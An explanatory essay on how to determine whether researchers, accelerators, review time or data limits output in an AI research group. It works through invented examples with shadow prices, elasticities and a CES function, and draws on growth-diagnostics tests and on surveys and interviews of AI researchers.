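# Measuring Which Resource Binds in a Research Organization

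## What it means for a resource to bind

A research organization produces results from staff time, equipment, data, and the attention of the people who review work and decide what happens next. At any given moment, one of these resources usually limits output more than the others do. Economists and operations researchers call it the binding constraint, meaning the resource whose increase would raise output most if the others were held fixed. Some of the other resources may be partly idle, and spending more on any of them would add little to output.

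AI laboratories spend heavily on both people and accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) on which researchers train and run models, so misjudging which resource binds is expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI systems speed up AI research, using five inputs: human researchers, experimental compute, inference compute, data and training compute. Experimental compute is accelerator time for research runs, such as testing a new architecture. Inference compute for research is accelerator time for running AI agents that write code, launch experiments or do other research work. Training compute goes into the final run of a released model. Inference compute for research was probably a minor item until coding agents arrived. The paper cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding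 inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on it. The paper includes reviewers and managers in labor, but it makes sense to count them separately, since a group can have plenty of people to run experiments and too few to judge the results.

### A group of 40 people and 512 accelerators

In this hypothetical example, a research group employs 40 researchers at $400,000 a year each, or $16 million in all, and rents 512 accelerators around the clock at $2.50 an hour each, or $11.2 million a year. Each week it has 1,600 researcher-hours (40 people at 40 hours) and 86,016 accelerator-hours (512 chips at 168 hours). Its output is the number of experiments it finishes. This measure is crude because experiments differ in value, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

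Suppose an experiment needs 20 researcher-hours and 400 accelerator-hours. A group has enough researcher time for 80 experiments a week and enough accelerator time for 215, so it finishes 80 and leaves about 54,000 accelerator-hours unused. One more researcher-hour would yield 0.05 experiments, while one more accelerator-hour would yield none. These are the resources' shadow prices, meaning the extra output from one more unit of each, regardless of its market price. Researcher time binds here, and would continue to bind until the group had about 107 researchers, enough to use all the accelerator time.

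If each experiment grows to 2,000 accelerator-hours and still takes the same amount of researcher time, the accelerators have room for only 43 experiments. Running them takes 860 of the researchers' 1,600 hours. Compute binds, because another accelerator-hour adds 0.0005 of an experiment while another researcher adds nothing.

The binding resource changed between these two calculations because the work changed, while the group's staff and prices stayed the same. The switch comes at about 1,075 accelerator-hours per experiment, where both resources run out together. A group whose experiments grow with the models it studies can cross that line without noticing, and may then spend its next budget on the wrong resource by relying on an answer that was right a year ago.

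### When one input can replace another

The calculation above assumes that research uses resources in fixed proportions, but research groups can substitute one resource for another. A researcher can spend a day making training code faster to save accelerator time. If she has no time to work out which three of twenty settings matter, she can run all twenty in parallel. AI agents also convert accelerator time into something that resembles researcher time.

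Suppose the invented group, whose experiments each take 2,000 accelerator-hours, finds two ways to use fewer. Optimizing the code first brings an experiment to 25 researcher-hours and 1,500 accelerator-hours. Adding a careful pilot run brings it to 30 and 1,300. The best plan is then about 40 experiments a week of the first kind and 20 of the second, which uses up both the researchers' and the accelerators' hours. The group now runs 60 experiments a week, up from 43, with the same chips. Both shadow prices are now above zero, at 0.016 of an experiment per researcher-hour and 0.0004 per accelerator-hour.

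The shadow prices alone do not show which resource binds, because an hour of a person and an hour of a chip are not comparable amounts. One remedy is to compare elasticities. An input's elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. In the invented group, one percent more accelerator time (860 hours) gives 0.57 percent more experiments, an elasticity of 0.57. One percent more researcher time (16 hours) gives 0.43 percent more. With the fixed recipe and small experiments, the elasticities were 1 for people and 0 for accelerators.

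Another remedy is to compare equal sums of money. A researcher-hour costs the group about $192, so an extra $10,000 a week buys 52 researcher-hours, which yield 0.8 of an experiment. The same sum buys 4,000 accelerator-hours, which yield 1.6 experiments. Compute still binds by either comparison, though by a much narrower margin than before the group learned to economize. Comparing hour with hour would have wrongly favored researchers, because a researcher-hour yields about 40 times as much as an accelerator-hour but costs 77 times as much.

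How far this kind of trading can go depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. If accelerator time becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researcher time, and the invented group responds by using 5 percent more accelerator-hours per researcher-hour, the elasticity is 0.5. If the group had used 20 percent more, it would be 2. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The fixed recipe is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero.

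The elasticity of substitution between accelerators and people hardly matters for small changes. Suppose a textbook production function has a constant elasticity of substitution, and output starts with an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to each input. Doubling the accelerators alone then raises output by 33 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2. A group planning next quarter's purchases can tolerate that uncertainty. With a hundred times the accelerators, however, output rises thirtyfold in the second case but not quite twofold in the first, where no number of accelerators could more than double it. Forecasts of how far cheap AI labor could speed up research depend on the elasticity of substitution for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues treat any input as a possible bottleneck to the degree that it complements the others.

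Nobody has a good estimate of how well labor and experimental compute replace each other in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 using variation in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Expensive, busy, or a source of complaint

A resource's price, how busy it is, and how much staff complain about it may not track its shadow price, though people often infer from these signs that the resource binds.

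The resource a group spends most on is not necessarily the one that binds. The invented group spends $16 million on researchers and $11.2 million on accelerators, yet with experiments of 2,000 accelerator-hours and the fixed recipe, its researchers have nothing to do for almost half the week. What the group pays for a resource depends on the market in which it buys. Its spending is informative about elasticities if it divides its budget well, but that is a doubtful assumption. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) explains that subsidies, rationing and price ceilings open a gap between the price an observer sees and the real scarcity of a resource. Many research groups hand out accelerators by quota, so a researcher pays nothing for an hour that may be very scarce.

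It is easy to mistake a busy resource for a binding one, because dashboards show how busy each resource is. In the group with experiments of 400 accelerator-hours, researchers could fill the 54,000 spare hours with extra random seeds and wider parameter sweeps that change no conclusion. Every accelerator would then be running, but adding one more would still contribute almost nothing. Spare capacity is better evidence that a resource does not bind, because in the simple calculation a resource with hours to spare has a shadow price of zero. Even spare capacity can mislead in a real cluster, where chips may sit idle because researchers have stopped asking for runs that they expect a manager to refuse.

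Researchers complain most about the delays they see. A researcher sees the job queue every morning, but she may never learn that a reviewer left her proposal waiting for nine days, or that a missing dataset stopped a project she would have joined. She may also name a resource as the constraint because she wants more of it.

### Four tests from growth economics

Economists who advise governments have worked on a similar problem for two decades. A poor country may lack schools, roads, credit and reliable courts at once, and its government cannot repair everything. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued against giving such a government a long list of reforms. They assign each distortion in the economy a multiplier, which is the welfare gain from easing that distortion slightly, ignoring its effects elsewhere. The multiplier is essentially a shadow price, and it falls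 to zero when the constraint no longer binds. They advise easing the distortion with the largest multiplier, which may not be the largest distortion. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from repealing the tax if it lacks projects worth financing.

They concede that easing one constraint can aggravate another. A research group that doubles its headcount also doubles the number of proposals its reviewers must read. Because such side effects are hard to predict, they bet on easing constraints where the direct effect looks large enough to outweigh them.

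Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) turned the approach into a manual, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. They call it a "mindbook" because it offers a way of thinking rather than a fixed procedure. Santos and Hani adapt four of its tests to check whether a shortage of skills is holding back a country's growth. With some changes, the tests also apply to a research group.

1. The shadow price should be high. Brazil and El Salvador both had workforces with little schooling by Latin American standards. The obvious conclusion is that both needed more education. But Hausmann and colleagues found that the returns to schooling in Brazil were about the highest in the region, while in El Salvador they were below the regional average, so that employers there were not paying much for the little education available. Scarcity in the economic sense needs a buyer as well as a small stock. For a research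 group, a low ratio of accelerators to people therefore proves nothing by itself. Since there is usually no internal market, an analyst has to look for what people would give up: whether a team lead would trade an open position for 18 more accelerators (which cost about the same as one researcher at the invented group's prices), or how long researchers will wait for a run before they drop it.

2. Output should move when the resource moves. In Brazil, growth picked up when foreign finance became easier to get and fell when it tightened. El Salvador received a large inflow of money from emigrants, which is a kind of natural experiment in extra savings. Domestic savings fell almost one for one, total investment did not noticeably change, and Hausmann and colleagues concluded that savings were not what held the country back. A research group has such episodes too: a new cluster comes online,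 a hiring freeze begins, an outage takes away half the chips for two weeks. If completed work hardly changes after the cluster arrives, compute was probably not binding. The opposite result is weaker evidence than it looks. Brazil's finance eased partly because commodity prices rose, and high commodity prices could help growth by other routes; in the same way, a new cluster tends to arrive together with new projects and new management attention.

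3. People should be trying to get around the constraint. Where compute binds, researchers borrow quota from other teams, rent cloud machines out of a travel budget, shrink their models, or launch jobs at three in the morning. Where people bind, they hire contractors, pass coding to AI agents, and skip writing up results. Workarounds cost effort, which makes them harder to fake than complaints. Their absence says less, since a security rule may forbid outside machines to people who badly need them.

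4. Those who need the resource least should do best. Hausmann's illustration is the Sahara, where camels thrive and hippopotamuses are rare, which suggests that water limits animal life there. In a research group, one would sort projects by the accelerator-hours they use per researcher-hour and see which kind prospers. If the small-model and theory projects finish on time while the large-model projects stall, compute is the suspect. If the compute-hungry projects do well and the ones that need weeks of careful human analysis languish, it is people. (Projects also differ in difficulty, so a handful of them will not settle much.)

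The camel example suggests that asking people what holds them back may mislead. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, a post on a World Bank blog, Hahn reports Rodrik's worry that successful firms may be the wrong ones to ask about obstacles, because they succeeded by needing little of whatever is scarce. Hahn is not convinced, and suggests that a camel living in a desert would still worry about water. He also proposes two sets of constraints, those that slow existing firms and those that keep new firms from appearing, and says that only data can show whether they overlap. This distinction seems the more useful part of his reply, because researchers can say what slows their running projects, but asking them misses the projects that nobody started because they needed the whole cluster. The people who would have proposed those projects may have left.

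None of the tests is conclusive alone. Lejarraga (2009), in *Beyond the Financial Crisis*, surveyed growth diagnostics for fifteen African countries and found that the studies rarely ended with one binding constraint. She also warns that prices reflect scarcity poorly in economies with many distortions, and a laboratory that allocates its main resource by quota resembles such an economy. Santos and Hani distinguish a stock that is too small from one that is in the wrong place. High returns to university education combined with many unemployed graduates may point to poor matching or poor quality more than to a lack of graduates. If one team in the invented group cannot get accelerators while another holds 200 that it barely uses, the tests will show that compute binds for the first team, and the cheapest fix is to move chips between them.

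### The theory of constraints

Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who became a business consultant, popularized a related idea, the theory of constraints, in his novel *The Goal* (1984). It holds that a plant produces no faster than its slowest step, so an hour saved anywhere else is wasted. His method has five steps, which can be applied to the invented group when compute binds. The first is to identify the constraint, here the accelerators. The second is to exploit it by getting more out of the chips the group already has, as with the code that brought an experiment down from 2,000 accelerator-hours to 1,500. The third is to subordinate everything else to it, so that researchers keep a stock of well-prepared runs ready and no chip waits for a person. The fourth is to elevate it, which means buying more chips. The fifth is to repeat the process, because relieving one constraint moves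 it somewhere else. The order is useful because it puts free improvements before the purchase. The theory is less helpful where inputs can replace one another and two or three of them matter at once, and the method works only if the constraint is identified correctly. skills.sh's *Constraint Awareness*, a shared instruction file for AI agents, applies the five steps to teams that run several coding agents and specifies the constraint in advance as the review, validation and decisions that people cannot delegate. That may well be true of many such teams, but a group that takes it as given skips measuring its own constraint.

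## Asking researchers what slows their work

The quickest way to start looking for a binding constraint is to ask researchers what slows them down. Interviewing each of the 40 people in the invented group for an hour would take 2.5 percent of the group's research time for one week, and an eight-minute questionnaire would take a little over five hours in total. Researchers also know things that a cluster's records don't show, such as a project one of them thought of but never proposed. But people report only the delays they notice and remember, and they usually suspect that somebody will act on their answers, which may affect what they say.

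### Whom to ask

A group this small can send the questionnaire to everyone and keep the long interviews for about a dozen people whose work differs. The dozen should include people who run the group's largest experiments and people who rarely use the cluster, because they will probably name different obstacles. It should also include people whose own time may be the constraint, such as reviewers, the engineers who run the cluster, and whoever approves access to data. The interviewers could also call one or two researchers who recently left, since they no longer gain anything from a larger quota.

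*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combines a survey with interviews about what keeps researchers in AI safety and ethics from running studies with human participants. Among resource shortages, respondents ranked lack of time first, then funding, then access to participants. Junior researchers need particular attention because these shortages affected them most, and they depend on their immediate surroundings for access and legitimacy. Career and publication pressure got a low average rating in the survey, but the interviews showed that it severely limited a few individuals. A dozen interviews may reveal a constraint that is hidden in the average of forty questionnaires.

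An answer of "lack of time" needs a follow-up question about where the time went. A researcher may have spent it fixing code, sitting in meetings or waiting for chips, and each of these suggests that a different resource is the constraint.

Interviewers also risk hearing one opinion many times. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report 25 interviews from August and September 2025. They asked early participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, but opinions still clustered by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants also said that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think alike. Members of one team probably share opinions too, so interviewers learn less from six interviews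 within a team than from six across the group.

### What to ask

Open questions should come before any list of resources. A list that offers compute, data and staff will produce answers about compute, data and staff, and a researcher whose real trouble is a slow approval process may simply pick the nearest item. A workable order for an hour's interview is:

1. What did you work on last week, day by day?
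2. Which project did you most recently drop or make smaller, and what was the original plan?
3. What made you change it, and what had you tried before that?
4. What are you waiting for today, from whom, and since when?
5. Is there a project you thought about and never proposed? Why not?
6. (Now with a list of resources on the table.) Which of these did most to hold back the project you dropped or shrank?

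The question about the last dropped or shrunken project matters most. People asked in general what slows them down tend to repeat their group's usual complaints. A particular project has a date, a plan and a reason, and a colleague who worked on it can confirm them. *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) used a similar technique, in which interviewers asked developers for specific examples of AI use within each task to reduce selective memory, exaggeration and mistaken attribution. Asking about the last project is better than asking about the worst one, which is usually a story the researcher has told many times.

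The interviewer should then ask a follow-up question or two about the reason. Someone who halved a parameter sweep "because of quota" may have been running code that used the chips inefficiently, in which case two days of an engineer's time would have let them run the full sweep. The shortage would then be of engineering time, although the first answer suggested accelerators.

Whoever sets budgets should neither conduct the interviews nor see individual answers. Field and colleagues explained their anonymity practices at the start of each interview, replaced names with pseudonyms, and let participants skip questions and review their quotations before publication. Pseudonyms offer little protection in a group of 40, because colleagues can recognize a person from details such as who ran the largest model last spring. Somebody outside the line of management therefore has to hold the notes and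 pass on only counts and merged descriptions. The interviewer should also tell researchers, before the first question, that no individual answer will change their team's quota. That promise has to be kept, or researchers will have little reason to answer candidly in the second round.

Two people should sort the answers into categories separately and then compare results. In the study by Field and colleagues, one person developed the categories and applied them to the transcripts, and an AI model helped with some of the tallies. The paper lists the lack of a comparison as a limitation, because nobody can tell whether a second reader would have counted the same answers under "compute".

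### Eight interviews about research work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives one of the more detailed accounts of how AI researchers describe their work. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, and found them through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, two were in open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one was at a start-up. Each interview lasted an hour and followed a prepared guide that left room for follow-up questions.

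Owen mainly wanted to know which parts of the work AI could automate. Participants described a typical day in the first 10 to 20 minutes, then predicted how AI would change their tasks, and spent most of the remaining time judging proposed tests for AI agents. He asked the open question first, and asked for views on a debugging test only if the participant had not already brought up debugging. An interviewer looking for constraints can also start with open questions, because an obstacle that someone mentions unprompted is better evidence than one that someone agrees to.

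The participants described research as a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, and analyzing the result, often going back a step when something breaks. Six stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, though their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight said that engineering and debugging are important and take a long time. One estimated that debugging made up about 70 percent of his coding time, if that includes everything after the first failure. More senior participants did less of the engineering themselves because they were managing people who did it.

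This suggests that engineering time may be the binding constraint, but does not establish it. One participant said the choice of topic at the start has "such high leverage" because an unimportant topic makes the rest of the project unimportant too. If that is right, another hour spent choosing between projects could add more to output than another hour of debugging, even though debugging takes up far more of the week.

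Participants differed in how much they talked about compute. Those who worked at small scale barely mentioned running experiments as work in itself. Two who worked on large runs described it as a burden, and one of them kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each should run. Three of the eight also thought that scarce compute could hold back AI agents, since laboratories might prefer to use spare capacity for experiments and larger models. A different group of eight could easily have given different answers, depending on how many of them trained large models.

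Owen acknowledges that his participants estimated how they spend their time rather than measuring it, and he suggests screen recording as a next step. Their answers also differed widely when he asked how much time they would save with an agent that could implement well-defined experiments. One participant said 60 percent of his time, and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". Their work may differ that much, or they may have pictured different agents. Owen did not ask anyone to rank compute, people and data against one another, so the interviews cannot show that engineering binds more tightly than accelerators do.

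The tools have also changed. Participants in 2024 were talking about coding assistants such as Copilot, which most expected to improve without taking over whole tasks. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Noting that coding is only part of research, he estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output there. The estimate, which some of his colleagues dispute, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if the true gain is smaller, engineering probably takes up less of a researcher's week at such a company than Owen's participants described. Two of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 already said that the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones rather than in engineering.

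### The CSET survey

In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers about their resources (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 and had a US affiliation at the time. Because most people on such a list are academics, the team added 3,894 industry addresses, starting from LinkedIn profiles. It refined the questions in interviews with researchers, sent three pilot versions to random samples of 500 people, and ran the main survey in June and July 2022.

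The team received 410 complete and 123 partial answers. If every address got an invitation, that is a response rate of 1.7 percent. People who answered a survey about compute may well care more about compute than those who didn't, or they may just have had more time. CSET also collected 47 answers through its networks and found that adding them changed none of the core results. This is only mildly reassuring, because those 47 people also chose to answer.

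Respondents rated how much different resources had mattered to the project they considered their most significant in the past five years. Ninety percent called specialized knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. But a rating of importance reflects what would happen if a resource disappeared, which may have little to do with its shadow price. Skill is important to nearly every research project, even in a group that already has more skilled people than it can supply with chips, so these ratings don't identify the binding constraint.

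Gelles and colleagues asked people to imagine that the budget of their current or most recent project had doubled, and to name their first spending priority. This came closer to identifying the binding resource than the ratings of importance did, because respondents had to choose. About 52 percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The 52 percent combines two answer options, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers", so it overstates the lead of any single kind of purchase.

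In the most relevant questions, respondents reported how often over the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or researchers. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. But they revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. Because compute was short, 76 percent had revised a project at least "sometimes," while 43 percent had never rejected one. A shortage of compute seems to shrink projects more than it stops them. Counting only canceled projects would miss most of that effect, so the interview should also ask about projects that shrank.

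Researchers who already used a lot of compute wanted more. They worried more than lighter users about future access, changed their plans more often for lack of compute and, according to CSET's summary of the survey, more often made it their first budget priority. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues think that researchers may choose fields that need a lot of compute and then run short of it. They warn that a general subsidy for compute could therefore widen the gap between heavy and light users. A single group would do better to report answers separately for heavy and light users, because a combined average could hide these differences.

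The survey predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and covers mostly academics, who gave 67 percent of complete answers, against 29 percent from industry. The team found too few language-model researchers and heavy users to draw strong conclusions about them. Gelles and colleagues write that compute limits progress on large foundation models, though they expected this to affect a small minority of researchers. More recent evidence suggests that academics have little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no cloud budget. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66 percent of scientists rated their satisfaction with computing at three out of five or lower, and it reports typical waits of days to weeks. These figures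 don't compare compute with staff or data, so they cannot overturn the CSET ranking, but they make it unsafe to assume that academics would answer the same way today.

### Why sincere answers mislead

Among the CSET respondents, academics reported more often than industry researchers that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it, yet they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. One respondent offered a possible explanation, describing "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita give the same explanation for academics generally, saying that researchers with little compute have long since moved to topics that need little of it. They add that more compute might still help the next set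 of researchers, or make it possible to solve problems that are out of reach now.

Rodrik's worry about camels applies here. Researchers who have adapted to a shortage are sincere when they say it does not slow them, because they are describing their current projects. Asking about projects they never proposed reveals some of the missing work. New hires may be an even better source, because for their first few months they still remember what they planned to do before they learned what the cluster allows.

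Complaints can also serve as budget requests. A researcher who names accelerators as the obstacle may get more of them at no personal expense. This need not be dishonest, since people easily come to believe that what they want is important. When CSET asked survey respondents which resources they would find useful for the government to provide, 325 picked grant funding, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff, although the same people had reported dropping projects for lack of researchers more often than for lack of compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people prefer flexible help, and compute can serve any computation while outside staff may not fit the job. Their explanation seems plausible, and it implies that asking researchers what they want measures something different from asking what slows their work.

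Self-interest can also lead researchers to play down compute. In the CSET survey, 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, but only 40 percent expected it to do so over the next. The figure for better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 percent. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarized the survey, CSET warned of some self-interest and self-importance in these answers. Researchers produce algorithms, so a forecast that algorithms will matter more implies that researchers will too. A staff survey in which everyone names talent as the key to success deserves as much suspicion as one in which everyone asks for chips.

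Finally, researchers notice waiting in a queue far more readily than slow thinking, such as taking three weeks to see that an experiment was pointless. Owen could not say how long his participants spent forming hypotheses, because that work overlaps with reading and designing experiments. They described it as quick, perhaps partly because they could see little of it as a separate activity. Reported waiting also overstates lost time, because researchers often do other useful work while a job is in the queue. Ten hours of queueing may delay a researcher by ten hours or not at all.

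An interviewer can reduce this bias by asking what the researcher did during her last wait, and by asking about decisions as well as delays, such as which experiment she would not run again and when she could have known that. Some bias will remain, which is one reason to check interviews against measured project time.

### Asking about value instead of speed

Even a precise question can measure the wrong quantity. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI tools affected their work. Academics and PhD students formed the largest group (129 people), ahead of software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked the same people in three different ways how much more value they were producing, the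 medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Both kinds of answer can be honest. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose this takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week, and AI does not change the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic can correctly claim to have worked 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would not have made the website without AI, and it hardly improves the research.

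An earlier METR (2026) note on how people change their tasks when AI arrives distinguishes three questions: how much faster AI makes the tasks people would have done without it, how much faster it makes the tasks they choose once they have it, and how much more valuable their work becomes. In the website example, the first figure is 1, the second is 3.9, and the third is probably a little above 1. Estimates from actual work can have the same problem. METR (2026) analyzed the records of seven of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code and estimated time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they did with it. METR treats this range as a soft upper limit and considers the true productivity gain substantially lower.

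With more chips, researchers might finish their parameter sweeps much sooner, and they would say so, even if no conclusion changed. An interviewer who asks "How many hours did you wait for accelerators last month?" therefore learns only about speed. It is better to ask whether the wait made any result too late to use or left any conclusion weaker than it should have been.

METR makes value concrete in its survey questions. One version asks how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asks how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. A third asks what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. Answers to the months and fraction questions should be roughly reciprocal, since if a month's work with AI would have taken two months without it, a month without AI yields half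 the value. METR found a clear discrepancy between them. Asking both questions gives an analyst a rough idea of how much the wording affects the answers, though agreement would not prove that either answer is right.

METR has good reason to be cautious about the numbers. In its earlier randomized trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup, and METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the earlier result and corrected for it. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and many who did complained that the survey was long.

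METR advises AI companies to define the quantity carefully, survey enough people, and ask managers or people who study productivity rather than the individuals concerned. It would also ask fewer questions in its own survey. The advice about managers is sensible for measuring AI tools, but it is harder to follow when the question is which resource binds. Managers can compare projects and see which ones mattered, but they are often the ones who will argue for next year's accelerators or open positions. They may also never hear about runs that their staff made smaller. A group should probably ask both managers and researchers, keep the two sets of answers apart, and look closely at any project where they disagree.

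METR also asked people what they would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median participant said they would give up 29 percent of their salary, but answers varied enormously, and METR regards the evidence as weak, partly because employers rather than employees capture most of the value. A research group that tries this should therefore ask about the team's resources rather than personal pay.

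### What 24 out of 40 means

All 40 researchers in the invented group answer the questionnaire. Of these, 24 name waiting for accelerators as their main obstacle, 10 name engineering, and 6 name review or access to data. A manager who treats these answers as votes would order more accelerators.

How strongly the 24 answers suggest that compute binds depends on how many researchers would have complained about waiting for it anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 percent name waiting when compute binds, and 50 percent still name it when compute does not bind, because queues are so noticeable. If the researchers answer independently, 24 out of 40 is almost equally likely in the two cases, since the ratio of the probabilities is 1.4²⁴ × 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.9. The manager would learn almost nothing from the result. If only 20 percent complained when compute did not bind, the same 24 answers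 would be overwhelming evidence that it does.

The answers are also not independent, because all 24 people watch the same queue. One crowded week before a conference deadline could explain most of them. A queue can also form while chips sit idle, if one team has reserved more than it uses. The six people who named review or data may be the only ones whose projects are far enough along to need a reviewer. If everyone's work eventually has to pass through the same two reviewers, a problem that six people mention could hold up the whole group.

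The manager can learn more from the 24 by going back to the question about the last project each of them dropped or shrank. If most can name a particular run they cut down for lack of chips, and the conclusion that suffered, compute is a strong candidate for the binding constraint. It is a weaker candidate if they mainly remember mornings spent watching the queue while they got on with other work. She can also repeat the questionnaire a few months later, ideally after the queue has become noticeably shorter or longer. That would give her a rough measure of how many people complain about waiting however long the queue is.

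## Asking what more compute or more staff would change

A manager choosing between chips and hires needs to know how much more research each would produce. A researcher's complaint about the job queue doesn't provide that. One way to find out is to ask a counterfactual question about how much output would change if one resource changed by a stated amount. CSET came close when it asked respondents about a doubled budget, but it asked what they would buy, not how much more research they would complete.

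Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. Ideally, they say, laboratories would give teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and compare what they achieve, but that is expensive. An experiment that varied AI labor instead of human labor would cost less, and a survey would cost even less. The paper reports no answers from managers, so the answers here come from the invented group.

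### Turning answers into elasticities

The head of the invented group thinks that doubling the researchers would multiply output by 1.25, doubling compute would multiply it by 1.5, and doubling both would multiply it by 1.9. If an input has an elasticity of e, doubling it multiplies output by 2 to the power e. The elasticity is therefore the base-2 logarithm of her estimated multiplier, which gives 0.32 for staff and 0.58 for compute.

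She needs prices to compare the two. One percent more compute costs $112,000 a year and raises output by 0.58 percent, while one percent more staff costs $160,000 and raises it by 0.32 percent. An extra $1 million a year would therefore raise output by roughly 5.2 percent if she spent it on accelerators and 2 percent if she spent it on researchers, so on these answers compute binds.

The head's answer about doubling both staff and accelerators is useful before any further arithmetic. Her answer of 1.9 means she sees almost nothing else holding the group back. If she had said 1.2, with 1.1 for each resource alone, the main constraint would be something else that she assumed would stay the same, such as data or the two people who review everything. The next question for her would be what doubling the review time would do.

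These are still guesses, and managers may guess too high. An earlier METR trial found that developers badly overestimated how much AI sped them up, and METR says surveys have generally reported larger productivity gains than field experiments, though it is hard to tell how much larger. Exaggerating every answer equally barely affects the comparison. If the true figures were the square roots of the head's answers (1.12, 1.22 and 1.38), both elasticities would halve and compute would still yield 2.6 times as much per dollar. Uneven exaggeration would distort the comparison more. For example, a manager who wants chips will probably exaggerate the benefit of compute more than the benefit of staff.

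### Solving for the elasticity of substitution

The same three answers also contain an estimate of how easily people and accelerators replace each other. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For two inputs it is:

Y = [a·Sʳ + (1 − a)·Cʳ]^(v/r)

Y is output, S is staff and C is compute, each measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much staff matters. The exponent v sets the returns to scale, so doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^v. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). Cunningham and colleagues also keep returns to scale separate, by combining the inputs into an index of research effort and then asking how strongly discoveries respond to it.

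With three answers, an analyst can solve for the three unknowns:

1. Doubling both inputs gives 2^v = 1.9, so v is 0.93.
2. Doubling staff alone gives a·2ʳ + (1 − a) = 1.25^(r/v). Doubling compute alone gives a + (1 − a)·2ʳ = 1.5^(r/v).
3. Adding these two equations removes a. Because 2^v is 1.9, 2ʳ equals 1.9^(r/v). Writing x for r/v leaves 1.9ˣ + 1 = 1.25ˣ + 1.5ˣ.
4. The value x = 0 satisfies this equation whatever the answers were, so it is useless. A spreadsheet finds the other solution by trial, at x = −0.14.

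Then r is −0.13, a is 0.36, and the elasticity of substitution is about 0.89. Staff and compute are only mild complements in this group.

A shortcut shows whether compute and staff are complements or substitutes without solving for the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the gain from doubling both inputs is the product of the two separate gains, here 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875. A higher answer implies complements and a lower one implies substitutes. The head's answer of 1.9 is barely above 1.875, and nobody can imagine a doubled research group precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 1.8. If she had said 1.8, the elasticity would have been 1.8 (the match is a coincidence), and if she had said 2.0, it would have been 0.63. All the answers in the table are invented, and the last column is what the formula predicts for ten times the compute with the same staff.

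| Twice the staff | Twice the compute | Twice both | Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 4.4 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.89 | 3.65 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 2.95 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 1.11 |

The bottom row is for a different invented manager, who expects little gain from more of either resource alone but a large gain from more of both. Her group is close to the fixed recipe, so ten times the compute would raise its output by only 11 percent, and doubling the compute would raise it by almost as much.

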